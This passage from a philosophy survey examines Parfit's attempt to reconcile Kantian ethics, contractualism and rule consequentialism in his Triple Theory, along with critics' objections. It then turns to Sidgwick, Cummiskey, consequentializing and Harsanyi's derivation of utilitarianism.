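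The next problem was the use of maxims. An egoist whose only maxim is to do whatever is best for himself could not will that everyone else be an egoist. The formula then implies that everything he does is wrong, even saving a drowning child in the hope of a reward. Kant's own maxim "Never lie" raises the same problem. He could not rationally will that nobody ever lie to a would-be murderer, so by his own formula he acted wrongly whenever he followed that maxim and told someone the truth. Parfit therefore dropped maxims and looked at what a person is intentionally doing.

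The most important change addresses the case of a white hotel owner during segregation who turns away black guests. He could rationally will that every hotel owner do the same and that everyone approve, because he would lose nothing. Men who treat women as inferior and rich people who give nothing to the poor could also will that everyone act as they do. Asking "What if everyone did that?" does not help when the people doing it will never have it done to them.

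Parfit considered several solutions. Thomas Nagel suggested that we imagine being in everyone's position, and John Rawls that we imagine choosing without knowing who we are, a device that the economist John Harsanyi also used to defend utilitarianism. Parfit preferred an idea of Scanlon's, which is to ask what everyone could will instead of what the agent could will. The hotel owner's principle now fails, because the guests he turns away could not rationally will that everyone accept it. Parfit calls the result the Kantian contractualist formula and states it as follows:

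"Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will."

What people could rationally will depends on their reasons. Parfit thinks that facts about what is worth achieving give us reasons, whether or not we care about achieving it. We have personal reasons to care especially about ourselves and the people close to us, and impartial reasons to care about everybody. When these conflict, we often have sufficient reason to act on either kind. In his example, you and a stranger called Black are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either her life or your leg. You could rationally choose your leg, but you could also rationally choose her life, because dying is much worse than losing a leg. Black could not rationally choose to die for the sake of your leg. Saving her is therefore the only option that both of you could rationally choose.

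### From the formula to rule consequentialism

Suikkanen (2009), in *Introduction*, reconstructs Parfit's main argument from a draft of the book. In a slightly simplified form, it runs:

1. Everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.
2. There are some principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best.
3. Everyone has the strongest impartial reasons to choose those principles.
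4. Nobody has personal reasons that decisively outweigh these impartial reasons.
5. There are no other principles that everyone has sufficient reason to choose.
6. So the principles that would make things go best are the only ones everyone could rationally will, and everyone ought to follow them.

The conclusion is a form of rule consequentialism. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, because by the "best" outcome Parfit means the one everyone would have most reason to want from an impartial point of view.

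Premises 4 and 5 rely on the same kind of reasoning as the choice between Black's life and your leg. Someone who loses out under the best principles has personal reasons to reject them but impartial reasons to accept them, so she could rationally accept them. Under any other principles, Parfit argues, someone who lost out would have both personal and impartial reasons to reject them, so she could not rationally accept them.

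Parfit's last step brings in Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection. He argues that if there is only one set of principles that everyone could rationally choose, nobody could reasonably reject it. Anyone who rejected it would be asking for an alternative that someone else lacked sufficient reason to accept, and that person's objection to the alternative would probably be stronger.

Parfit calls the combined view the Triple Theory. It holds that an act is wrong just when some principle of a certain kind forbids such acts. The principle must be one of those that would make things go best if they were universal laws, one of the only ones that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws, and one that nobody could reasonably reject.

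### Six people on two rocks

Suppose the tide is rising around two rocks. One woman is stranded on the first and five people on the second, and a rescuer has time to reach only one rock. If such an emergency happens 1,000 times, we can compare three rules that rescuers might follow.

| Rule | People saved | Who could not rationally choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the five | 5,000 | Nobody, on Parfit's view |
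| Toss a coin | About 3,000 | Each of the five |
| Go to the one | 1,000 | Each of the five |

A rule consequentialist adds up the results of each rule. The rule of going to the five saves the most people and has no obvious side effect that would make it worse overall, so it is the best of the three.

Parfit's Kantian asks whether each of the six could rationally choose each rule. The woman on the first rock would die under the first rule, so she has a strong personal reason to reject it. But a coin toss would lose about 2,000 other lives over the 1,000 emergencies, and Parfit thinks this gives her sufficient reason to accept the first rule. Each of the five has both personal and impartial reasons to reject the other two rules, so the first rule is the only one that all six could rationally choose.

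Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time. The woman would die if the rescuer went to the five, and each of the five would die if he went to her, so no single complaint is stronger than any other. Scanlon breaks the tie by pointing out that if there were one person on each rock, the rescuer may go to either. If adding four more people to the second rock changed nothing, each of them could complain that his life had made no difference. Scanlon concludes that the rescuer should go to the five. Michael Otsuka and other critics have objected that this reasoning implicitly adds the complaints together, which Scanlon's method is supposed to avoid.

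All three tests favour the same rule, but most people would have chosen it without any theory. The objections to Parfit's argument concern harder cases.

### Whether one set of principles is best

Premise 2 assumes that some principles are better than all the others. In the draft of his book that critics discussed, Parfit took the best principles to be those that would make things go best if everyone, *or any other number of people*, accepted them. Ridge (2009) argues in *Climb every mountain?* that Parfit misunderstood how rule consequentialists should deal with different levels of acceptance.

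Suppose one moral code forbids all violence and another allows self-defence. To use illustrative numbers, the result of the first code is worth 100 if everybody accepts it, but only 20 if half do, because the other half can attack them freely. The second code is worth 90 if everybody accepts it and 70 if half do. Neither code is best at both levels of acceptance. If the best principles have to be best at every level, there may be none, and Parfit's theory would then forbid nothing.

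Ridge proposes choosing the code with the best average result across all levels of acceptance. Over the two levels in the example, the pacifist code averages 60 and the other code averages 80, so self-defence is permissible. Parfit could also use conditional rules, such as avoiding violence unless others use it first, as he did in answering a similar objection to Kant. Such rules would make it easier for one code to be best at every level, but would not guarantee that one is.

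Ridge's proposal seems reasonable, but according to Suikkanen, Ridge doubts that everyone could rationally will the principles it selects. The proposal would therefore rescue premise 2 but put premise 4 at some risk. Ridge thinks someone might still argue for convergence, but for quite different reasons from Parfit's.

### The person whom the best principles sacrifice

Premise 4 is hardest to believe when the stakes are personal. Chappell considers someone who would have to accept the deaths of her loved ones as well as her own. We are probably not required to put our own interests first, but many people think that a parent has decisive reason to protect her child and could not rationally choose otherwise.

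Parfit has two replies. His first is that the person is choosing principles for everybody at all times. The best principles might save millions more lives over history, and saving them would outweigh any reasonable partiality to her child. Chappell objects that this makes the answer depend on an irrelevant fact. If humanity were about to die out, there would be no millions to save, but it would be odd if this affected whether a parent must let her child die to save five strangers.

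Parfit's second reply is for people who still think the parent could not rationally agree. He suggests that in such cases we could ask what everyone would choose if they didn't know who they were. But he had earlier avoided this device by asking what people could will when they know their own situations. Chappell also asks what would justify making the parent ignore her relationship to her child if that relationship gives her decisive reasons.

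The best principles would not usually ask this much. They would leave parents free to favour their own children in most situations, because people's lives would go worse if nobody could do so. The objection therefore applies only to rare cases. But premise 4 is about everyone, so one person with decisive reasons to refuse would make it false.

In *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, McNaughton and Rawling (2014) see a tension elsewhere in premise 4. Parfit lets personal reasons count when somebody decides what to do, but thinks they cannot override impartial reasons when she chooses principles. Her reasons might therefore support a different act from the one the principles support. Parfit can reply that an act's wrongness is a further reason against it. McNaughton and Rawling answer that this counts the same considerations twice, once in choosing the principles and again in weighing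 the wrongness of breaking them.

### Killing one person to save five

A related objection affects premises 3 and 5. Parfit discussed a version of the footbridge case in which the person we could kill is called White. He argued that if White could rationally consent to dying as a side effect of our saving the five, she could also rationally consent to our killing her as a means of saving them. She would die either way, and in the second case her death would at least do some good.

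It is less clear that the five could rationally consent to our letting them die. If they could not, saving them by killing White is the only option everyone could rationally consent to, so we ought to kill her. Parfit admitted that many of us would find this hard to believe. In Transplant, rule consequentialists can appeal to patients' trust in hospitals, but the footbridge case involves no similar institution to protect.

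Otsuka suggests that everyone has strong impartial reasons to choose a principle against killing people as a means, even if more people die as a result. If this is right, Parfit could count these reasons when he decides which outcomes are best. But Chappell objects that the theory may then be consequentialist in name only, since it could forbid killing one person to save any number of others. If Parfit leaves these reasons out, the principles that do the most for people's well-being may not be the ones that everyone has most impartial reason to choose.

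Parfit replies that we may not appeal to our beliefs about which acts are wrong when we apply his formula. That would be circular, because the formula is supposed to tell us which acts are wrong. He compares two principles. One forbids us to destroy someone's leg as a means of saving another person's life. The other allows us to impose a burden on one person if this is the only way to save someone else from a much greater burden. Many people find the first principle more intuitive. But if they cannot say that destroying the leg is wrong, they have to explain what else is so bad about it. Defenders of the second principle only have to point out that losing your life is worse than losing your leg.

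Otsuka answers that our sense that the act is wrong may help us notice a reason that was there anyway. Harming someone as a means may be wrong because it is objectionable in itself. A person who learned this from moral intuition could still give that objection as a reason without mentioning wrongness. Chappell finds it incredible that the causal structure of a rescue could matter more than people's lives, but admits that this is more an insistence than an argument.

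Emphatic insistence will not persuade a deontologist. She has some support among philosophers, since most of those in the PhilPapers Survey would not push the man off the footbridge. Parfit's argument seems to work best for people who think that whether we harm someone as a means matters only because of its effects, and those people are already close to consequentialism.

Parfit's defense of premise 4 also makes premise 5 harder to defend. He supports premise 4 by being permissive about what people can rationally choose, but Chappell points out that the more permissive he is, the harder it is to exclude rival principles. If White can rationally accept death for the sake of the five, perhaps the five can rationally accept death for the sake of a ban on killing people as a means. Parfit has to say that the ban gives them too little reason to accept death, which brings the argument back to Otsuka's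 objection.

### Scanlon's limit on complaints

Scanlon asks only how strong each person's complaint is, and does not let several people combine theirs. In one of his cases, a television technician called Jones is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks. We could rescue him now by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match, or leave him until it ends. Scanlon thinks we must rescue him at once however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his.

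A consequentialist who only adds up benefits and burdens would disagree if enough people were watching, because their small disappointments would together outweigh an hour of pain. If the best principles allow us to leave Jones there and Scanlon's do not, the theories disagree about an act, and the Triple Theory fails.

Parfit thinks Scanlon should drop the restriction. He thinks people who object to adding up small benefits are really responding to the fact that one person is much worse off than the others, and that we can account for this by giving extra weight to the worse off. This helps Jones but does not guarantee his rescue. If his pain counts a hundred times as much as usual, the broadcaster needs a hundred times as many viewers to justify leaving him, and there could be that many.

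The restriction also has implausible results when applied strictly. Suppose we can save one person from losing two fingers or a thousand people from losing one finger each. The person who would lose two fingers has the strongest single complaint, so the restriction apparently requires us to let the thousand lose theirs. Parfit therefore has a good case for changing Scanlon's theory. But Scanlon introduced the restriction to explain what is wrong with sacrificing one person for small benefits to many, and a contractualism without it starts out much closer to consequentialism.

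### Whether the result is still Kantian

Several critics think Parfit's repairs removed what was distinctive about Kant. In the introduction to his collection of essays on Parfit, Suikkanen describes Seiriol Morgan's defence of Kant's original test. Morgan thinks we cannot rationally will something if willing it creates a contradiction in our own will. For example, someone who wills that nobody ever help anyone undermines his own freedom, which he is committed to just by having a will. Morgan argues that with this idea of rational willing, Kant would not need the repairs or end up with consequentialist conclusions.

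Susan Wolf thinks Parfit loses Kant's respect for autonomy. Kant condemned treating people in ways they cannot possibly consent to, and Parfit takes this to mean ways they could not *rationally* consent to. On that reading, what someone has good reason to accept can matter more than what she actually says. When the surgeon's patient refuses to give up his organs, his refusal seems important, whether or not he could rationally have agreed.

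Parfit accepts that actual consent often matters, and gives the example of a rapist whose victim could have consented but did not. But if everyone had a veto, you could stop rescuers from saving Black's life by refusing to give up your leg. This is a good reason not to require actual consent in every case, but it does not show how much weight actual consent should have in Transplant.

Barbara Herman thinks the combined theory leans strongly toward consequentialism. Kantians like her hold that an agent's reasoning is part of what makes an act right or wrong, and Parfit gave that up when he dropped maxims. Allen Wood objects to Parfit's method. Parfit adjusts principles until they fit our intuitions about imaginary cases, whereas Kant, as Wood reads him, begins with the value of humanity and works out what it requires. Wood also distrusts trolley cases because they leave out most of what we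 would normally want to know before deciding.

McNaughton and Rawling add that Parfit abandons Kant's account of reasons. On their reading, Kant thinks a consideration is a reason only if it passes his test, whereas Parfit starts with reasons that exist independently of it and uses them to decide what passes. They conclude that even if Parfit's Kantianism agrees with rule consequentialism, this is no evidence that a genuinely Kantian theory would.

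The historical Kant also reached different verdicts, such as the one about the last murderer on the island. Parfit thinks nobody can deserve to suffer, so he rejects this part of Kant's ethics.

Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, accepts that he is jettisoning a familiar part of Kant's view but denies that he is abandoning the view as a whole, just as sailors jettison cargo to save the passengers and crew. Many Kantians had regretfully concluded that the Formula of Universal Law could not be made to work, and Parfit thinks that his changes make it work. This is a fair defence of the claim that Kant had a valuable idea that we can improve, but it is less satisfying as a defence of the claim that Kantians and consequentialists agree, because Kantians disagree about which parts of Kant's view can be given up.

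Premise 1 is open to doubt whether or not the formula is Kantian. Gideon Rosen imagines a demon who will punish everyone if they all accept some true moral principle, such as one forbidding cruelty. Nobody could rationally will that everyone accept it, so Parfit's formula implies that we need not follow it. But a demon's threat cannot make cruelty permissible. Parfit could ask only what people could rationally will in worlds without demons, although this makes the formula look less like the supreme principle of morality.

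Rosen also thinks that acts are wrong because of more ordinary facts, such as that they cause pain. Parfit partly agrees. He says his formula describes a higher-level property that includes these facts and need not be the most important one in practice.

### Three theories or one

In 2021 a critic asked how many theories would be left if all these objections failed and Parfit's three theories agreed about every act. The critic argued that either answer is a problem for Parfit.

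Parfit's image of the mountain suggests that there are still three theories. The Kantian, the contractualist and the rule consequentialist now condemn the same acts but disagree about why those acts are wrong, much as physicists can make the same predictions but disagree about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. This makes the remaining dispute harder to settle. A new thought experiment can count against one theory but not the others only if the theories disagree about it, which they never will if Parfit is right.

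This is especially awkward for Parfit because of his strict view of disagreement. He thought that we cannot rationally keep a belief if people as well placed as we are reject it and we have no reason to think that we are more likely to be right. The three theorists disagree in this way about the foundations of their theories, so they should all give up their views about what makes acts wrong, unless one explanation is better in some other way, perhaps because it is simpler. Parfit also said that a defender of moral truth must show that deep disagreement would disappear under ideal conditions, and disagreement about why anything is wrong is among the deepest kinds of moral disagreement.

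A less strict realist can accept this result. She could say that we know many truths about which acts are wrong but do not yet know what explains them. This resembles Wedgwood's view that the foundations of a subject are its hardest part. The critic doubts that we should trust a complete list of right and wrong acts if we cannot explain it, but people knew that willow bark relieved pain long before they knew why. Still, they could test the bark by taking it, and a moral philosopher has no comparable way to check her verdicts.

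The name "Triple Theory" suggests the other answer, that there is now one theory. This removes the need to choose among three explanations, but only by rejecting some of them. Parfit says that the Triple Theory is one-third consequentialist because it agrees with consequentialists about which principles to follow, but that it is not consequentialist about why we should follow them. Consequentialists think that acts are right or wrong because of their outcomes, or because of rules that we should judge by their outcomes, so a consequentialist who accepts the Triple Theory has to give up that explanation.

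The Triple Theory and realism could still both be true. But the Triple Theory would then be one more theory that most philosophers could accept only by admitting that they were wrong about the foundations of ethics, and they have been rejecting such theories for centuries. Critics also disagree about which of its three parts is dominant. Charles Larmore, who compares the Triple Theory to the Christian Trinity, thinks the Kantian part is basic, Herman sees a mostly consequentialist theory, and Scanlon thinks it depends mainly on contractualism. Parfit seems to have regarded the Kantian formula as more fundamental than rule consequentialism.

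One might combine the two readings by saying that each theory gives part of the explanation. An act would be wrong partly because of its effects, partly because not everyone could will it, and partly because someone could reasonably object. Few Kantians, contractualists or consequentialists would accept this, because each thinks their own explanation is complete. The combined reading would also be hard to reconcile with Parfit's claim that the Triple Theory isn't consequentialist about why we should follow its principles.

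Both readings leave out many philosophers. Chappell notes that act consequentialists and virtue ethicists seem to be climbing different mountains. Parfit later argued that act consequentialism is closer to the other theories than it appears. Virtue ethics was the most popular theory in the PhilPapers Survey, so even if Parfit's argument succeeded completely, much of the disagreement that worried him would remain.

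Chappell also thinks that Parfit worried too much about actual disagreement. Even if every living philosopher became a Triple Theorist, there would still be coherent moral views that nobody held, and we could not refute them without assuming something their defenders would deny. A realist has to accept that such views are possible, whether or not anyone holds them. This seems right as a reply to a sceptic who demands proof. But if agreement among careful people is some evidence that they are right, as it normally is, Parfit had a reason to look for it.

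### Whether Parfit built the agreement in

McNaughton and Rawling doubt that the agreement is evidence of anything. Parfit changed the theories, and the more he changed them, the less surprising it is that they match. Their agreement is not evidence at all if he would have kept revising them until they agreed.

That is somewhat unfair to Parfit, because he did not make each revision in order to reach rule consequentialism. He dropped maxims because of the egoist who saves a child, and started asking what everyone could will because of the racist hotel owner. Almost any moral philosopher would want a theory to handle these cases. The step from the repaired formula to the best principles is an argument with premises that people can dispute. Parfit also told his audience in 2002 to expect surprising conclusions.

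But the three theories he ends up with are far from independent. He took from Scanlon the idea of asking what everyone could will, so the Kantian theory had become a kind of contractualism before he compared it with Scanlon's. He applied the same view of reasons throughout, one that makes it rational for people to accept large sacrifices for the greater good. He also judged every revision by his own intuitions. The theories' agreement therefore mostly reflects the assumptions and intuitions he used to revise them.

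Parfit's argument is more convincing as a conditional claim. If you accept his formula, his view of reasons and his ban on appealing to beliefs about wrongness, you have strong reason to accept a form of rule consequentialism. That would be an important result, even though it does not provide three independent pieces of evidence for a moral truth. The evidence for convergence would be better if Kantians, contractualists and consequentialists had each revised their own theory and arrived at the same principles. But Herman and Wood did not accept Parfit's revisions to Kant, and Scanlon called his reply "How I Am Not a Kantian".

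## Other attempts to unite rival theories

Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher and Parfit's hero, tried to reconcile rival theories more than a century before Parfit did. More recent philosophers have tried to derive consequentialism from Kant's premises, or to rewrite other moral theories as forms of consequentialism. Parfit made another attempt in his last book.

### Sidgwick on common sense and egoism

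In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick compared three ways of deciding what to do. An egoist aims at his own greatest happiness, and a utilitarian aims at everybody's. Someone who follows common-sense morality keeps to familiar rules that seem true without further argument, such as telling the truth and keeping promises.

Sidgwick looked for common-sense rules that were both precise and self-evident, and found hardly any. Everyone agrees that we should keep our promises, but people hesitate or disagree about whether a promise still binds if someone obtained it by fraud, if circumstances have changed greatly, or if the person who received it has died. Sidgwick thought a utilitarian could settle these cases by asking what good keeping the promise would do, including helping people rely on each other.

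He thought utilitarians could justify most of the rules themselves in the same way. Most people can love only a few others strongly, and if they tried to care equally about everybody, they would feel only what Aristotle called "watery kindness". A utilitarian can therefore agree with Mencius that parents should favour their own children, though for the impartial reason that this is better for everybody.

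This is mostly agreement in verdicts, and some of it results from Sidgwick letting utilitarianism decide wherever common sense was unclear. He also accepted exceptions, since he thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, because other people might follow the example badly. The surgeon in Transplant would not be found out, so hers is the kind of case in which Sidgwick's utilitarian might break the rule.

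Whether the two sides also agree on foundations depends on who is defending common sense. Someone who has never asked why promises bind can accept the utilitarian explanation without giving anything up, but a philosopher who thinks a promise binds us whether or not keeping it does any good would have to abandon that view to accept it.

Sidgwick could not reconcile egoism with the other theories. He found it self-evident that, from an impartial point of view, one person's good matters no more than another's. But he found it just as hard to deny that a person has reason to care specially about his own life, because it is the only one he will live. An egoist who claims that his happiness is good for the world has to admit that other people's happiness is too, but Sidgwick had no argument that would persuade an egoist who claims only that he ought to pursue his own happiness.

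Egoism and utilitarianism have different foundations, and they give different verdicts whenever someone can do more good by making a serious sacrifice, such as dying to save five strangers. If God rewarded people for such sacrifices, egoists and utilitarians would act alike, but Sidgwick did not think he could prove that God does. He called the conflict a dualism of practical reason, and he ended the first edition of *The Methods of Ethics* with the word "failure".

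One might reasonably answer that egoism is not a moral theory, so a theory of morality need not accommodate it. But this does not settle whether someone should follow morality or their own interests when the two conflict.

### Cummiskey's Kantian consequentialism

Sidgwick started from ordinary moral rules, whereas David Cummiskey's *Kantian Consequentialism* starts from Kant's view that we must treat every rational being as an end and never merely as a means. Cummiskey thinks that if rational beings have this special value, we should first secure the conditions under which they can live and reason, and then help them achieve their permissible ends. If we can save more of them by sacrificing one, it may be our duty to do so, at least in exceptional cases. He thinks Kant assumed a ban on such sacrifices without arguing for it.

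Many Kantians think their theory rules this out from the start. In *Korsgaard's Rejection of Consequentialism*, Cummiskey (2011) responds to Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian who argues that morality must come from the form of rational choice. A rational agent acts on principles that she could will as laws for everyone. Korsgaard objects that consequentialists begin with a goal, such as maximizing satisfaction, that reason alone does not give them.

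Cummiskey replies that Kant himself thought reason gives us some goals, including the happiness of others. Kant believed that strict duties, such as the duty not to kill, limit how we may pursue these goals, but Cummiskey says a Kantian has to prove that they do. He also sees no contradiction in willing that everyone be a consequentialist. A man who borrows money on a false promise needs other people not to do the same, but a consequentialist would welcome others acting the same way.

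In another argument, about honesty, Korsgaard claims that a utilitarian has to put truth before utility. A utilitarian values truth only when it is useful, but to find out when it is useful, she must at least tell herself the truth about its usefulness. Cummiskey answers that this shows how she must deliberate, not what makes acts right. He adds that a Kantian has the same problem, because she also needs to know the truth about whether a principle can be universal.

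These replies show that a ban on sacrificing people is harder to derive from Kant's premises than it looks, but they do not show that those premises support consequentialism. In *Cummiskey's Kantian Consequentialism*, Richard Dean (2000) argues that Cummiskey relies on an idea of value that Kant rejected. Cummiskey first identifies rational nature as valuable and then asks how we should respond to it. On Dean's reading of Kant, to be valuable just is to be the object of rational choice. We therefore cannot know that we should promote rational nature until we know how a rational agent would choose to treat it, and she might refuse to sacrifice one person for others.

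Parfit claimed that his three theories reach the same verdicts from different foundations, whereas Cummiskey claims to share Kant's foundations but reaches different verdicts. If Dean is right, Cummiskey does not share Kant's foundations either. Even if Cummiskey is right, most Kantians would have to change their minds about cases like Transplant before they agreed with consequentialists on more than premises.

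### Rewriting a duty as a ranking of outcomes

Other philosophers keep a theory's verdicts but change its form. Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, set out the basic method of what philosophers now call consequentializing. We count whatever is morally relevant about an act, according to a theory, as part of the act's outcome. If breaking a promise is wrong, for example, we count the broken promise as making the outcome worse. A consequentialist can then tell people to bring about the best outcome and also to keep their promises.

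This becomes difficult when breaking one promise would prevent someone else from breaking two. Baumann describes such a case in *Going Algorithmic*. Anna and Ben share a car. Anna has promised one person a lift this afternoon, Ben has promised lifts to two others, and there is time for only one of them to use the car. Many deontologists think that each should keep their own promises, so Anna should drive her passenger if she has the keys, and Ben should drive his if he has them.

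Suppose first that everyone shares one ranking of outcomes and each broken promise counts as −1. If Anna keeps her promise, Ben breaks two, for a total of −2. If she breaks hers by giving him the car, the total is −1. On this ranking she should break her promise, which a deontologist would reject.

Making Anna's promise more important does not help. If breaking it counted as −3, she should keep it, but Ben should then hand over the keys when he has them, because his two broken promises would count as only −2. Anna's duty requires the outcome in which she keeps her promise to rank above the one in which he keeps his, and Ben's duty requires the opposite, so no single ranking can satisfy both duties.

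Consequentializers solve this by giving each person a separate ranking. In the table, a broken promise counts as −3 in the ranking of the person who breaks it and −1 in everyone else's.

| Outcome | Shared ranking | Anna's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna keeps one promise, Ben breaks two | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| Anna breaks one promise, Ben keeps two | −1 | −3 | −1 |

Each of them now does best by keeping their own promises. Anna's ranking is supposed to measure how good the outcomes are from her position, not how good they are for her, since she may get nothing out of driving her passenger.

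The weights still need adjusting. If Ben had promised lifts to four people, keeping her promise would score −4 for Anna, and she should break it after all. Some deontologists would accept that, but an absolute ban on promise-breaking would need an infinite weight. Anna might also be able to avoid breaking two promises next week by breaking one today. If all her own broken promises count equally, she should break today's. A deontologist who disagrees needs a ranking that also changes over time, so that what Anna does now counts for more than what she will do later.

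### What consequentializers cannot rewrite

With this much freedom, it can seem that any moral theory could be turned into consequentialism. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some cannot. Campbell Brown takes consequentialism to mean that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and that an act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to a world that ranks higher. He proves that a theory fits this definition just when it meets three conditions:

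1. Which outcomes it is right to choose does not depend on who is choosing.
2. Every situation contains at least one right option.
3. If one option is right and another wrong in some situation, the second is never right in any situation where the first is available.

Anna and Ben's duties violate the first condition. Brown considers combining their rankings into one ranking of outcomes-for-a-person, but their duties don't determine whether one outcome is better relative to Anna than another is relative to Ben. Many combined rankings would produce the same verdicts, so Brown thinks there is no single thing, the good, that they both ought to maximize.

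A theory that absolutely forbids violating rights breaks the second condition if people sometimes cannot avoid violating one right or another, because it then permits none of their options. A consequentialist has to permit something when there are finitely many options, because a complete ranking of them always has at least one option at the top.

The third condition rules out theories on which an act only has to be good enough to be right. Suppose an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. If the options produce 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so the option worth 100 is right and the one worth 80 is wrong. If we replace the option worth 120 with one worth 60, the cut-off falls to 80, and the options worth 100 and 80 are both right. No fixed ranking can put the option worth 80 below the one worth 100 in the first case and level with it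 in the second.

Brown considers these limits good news for consequentialists, because a view compatible with every moral theory would be empty. The first limit is the most controversial. Most consequentializers accept a separate ranking for each agent, so their dispute with Brown is partly about how to use the word "consequentialism". *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* offers another way around the first limit, arguing that even an agent-neutral consequentialist can accept constraints like Anna's by assessing outcomes from a first-person perspective.

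### Why a consequentialist twin does not bring rivals together

Suppose a consequentializer succeeds with Kantian ethics. The resulting theory ranks outcomes so that each person always brings about the best one by obeying Kant. It agrees with Kantian ethics about every act, so it disagrees with act utilitarianism wherever Kantian ethics does. It forbids the surgeon to operate, while act utilitarianism still requires her to. Both sides can now describe their disagreement as one about how to rank outcomes, but it is no smaller. Dreier thought the important contrast was between theories that give everyone the same aims and theories that give different people different aims.

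The twin may also differ from the original in its foundations. Brown compares the consequentializer to someone hired to paint a red house blue who builds a blue copy of it instead. He thinks she can avoid this problem by defining "the good" as whatever we ought to maximize, but that is not what most people mean by it. A Kantian thinks the surgeon must not operate because the young man is a person who has said no, whereas the twin reaches the same verdict because the outcome ranks low.

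Dreier later argued that a theory and its consequentialist counterpart differ only in notation. According to Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Dreier thinks that when we call one outcome better than another, we mean little more than that it is the one to choose. If so, "it is wrong" and "it ranks lower" mean the same thing, and a Kantian who restates her theory in consequentialist terms gains only a new vocabulary. Schroeder also points out that consequentialists and Kantians both claim to explain what makes acts right, and that a Kantian may find her own explanation more convincing than the idea of maximizing the good.

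Philosophers can also restate consequentialist theories in deontological terms, which Baumann calls deontologizing. The crudest way is to list every act that a consequentialist theory forbids and add "don't" to each. Douglas Portmore suggested a subtler way, which is to claim that we treat people as ends exactly when we give their interests equal weight in maximizing total well-being. If we can restate both kinds of theory in each other's terms, we learn little from their labels about what divides them.

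In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore tries to keep both explanations. On the view he calls "Kantsequentialism", an act is right because no alternative has a higher-ranking outcome, and outcomes in which we respect people rank higher because we owe people respect. A commenter objected that this only mimics deontology, because deontologists like W. D. Ross think that having made a promise is itself a reason to keep it, not a reason to rank outcomes in a certain way. Either way, Kantsequentialism prohibits murdering one person to stop the mafia from murdering five, so a utilitarian would have to give up her own ranking of outcomes before the view could bring her closer to a Kantian.

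### Act consequentialism in Parfit's last volume

The Triple Theory left out act consequentialism, which had dominated Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. He returned to act consequentialism in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017). In *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, Hooker (2021) describes how Parfit tried to bring its verdicts closer to those of common-sense morality.

Parfit suggested that some acts are bad in themselves, apart from their effects. Suppose keeping a promise would produce 100 units of benefit and breaking it would produce 102. If breaking a promise has an intrinsic badness of 10, the total for breaking it is only 92, so we should keep it. We should still break it to save many lives, because that benefit would be much greater than 10. Ross held a similar view of promises, but he called the consideration a duty rather than a bad feature of the outcome.

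However, Parfit kept a single ranking for everyone. He thought that when nobody else is behaving wrongly, we should minimize the number of bad acts, whoever does them. Anna should then presumably give Ben the car. If someone threatens to kill several people unless we kill one, Parfit said we may plausibly refuse, because giving in would encourage more threats. That argument still depends on consequences, and it would fail if giving in encouraged no further threats. Brad Hooker doubts that most people would accept Parfit's view. They think a parent may have a duty to help her own children even if doing so leaves other parents unable to help theirs.

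Hooker also objects that the theory needs a separate assumption for each kind of act that is bad in itself. A rule consequentialist can explain the same verdicts with one principle. Parfit also came to prefer rule consequentialism, partly because of acts like pollution, which harm a great many people imperceptibly. An act consequentialist has to add up harms that nobody can notice, whereas a rule consequentialist can condemn the act because of what happens when many people do it.

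Parfit also argued that things would go better if most of us followed an improved version of common-sense morality than if most of us were pure act consequentialists, who would love nobody in particular. But a mixture might be better still, with a few act consequentialists among many people who follow ordinary rules. Sidgwick had considered such a mixture. Parfit dismissed it because he thought that moral truths hold for everyone, so we should all share one set of moral views. Hooker finds this surprising, because Parfit had long argued that the beliefs it would be best for people to have may not be the true ones. An act consequentialist can therefore welcome a world where people follow good rules and still think that an act is right only if it has the best outcome.

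Parfit also suggested that impartial reasons to do the most good might compete with morality from outside, as self-interest does. Act consequentialists would then accept what the Triple Theory says about which acts are wrong, but claim that we sometimes have more reason to do what is best than what is right. Two act consequentialists who had corresponded with Parfit concluded that his attempts to reconcile the theories had only limited success. They seem right, because his revisions bring the verdicts closer in some cases but do not reconcile the theories' foundations. If the surgeon asks what she has most reason to do, the Triple Theorist and the act consequentialist may still give her opposite answers, just as Sidgwick's egoist and utilitarian would.

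## Derivations of utilitarianism from impartiality

Sidgwick thought it obvious that one person's good matters no more than another's from an impartial point of view. But this doesn't imply that we should add people's good together. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Sidgwick took addition for granted, as did John Stuart Mill and R. M. Hare. The economist John Harsanyi tried to derive addition from impartiality and the standard theory of rational choice. If he succeeded, rational and impartial people should agree with utilitarians at least about which outcomes are better.

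### Measuring utility with gambles

Harsanyi relied on expected utility theory, which ranks prospects. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theory has four axioms:

1. **Completeness.** Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
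3. **Independence.** If A is better than B, it stays better when we mix both with the same chance of some third prospect. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a 50% chance of tea to a 50% chance of coffee if she gets water otherwise.
4. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If someone's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can measure them. Suppose a woman prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Paris, and prefers either to staying at home. We give Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between Paris and a gamble with a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of home, Paris has a utility of 0.7. The utility of a gamble is its expected utility, which we get by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results. A coin toss between Paris and home therefore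 has a utility of 0.35.

The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as it is on a thermometer, but the relative spacing of the options is fixed. Paris is 70% of the way from home to Rome on every scale that represents her preferences in this way.

### The impartial observer

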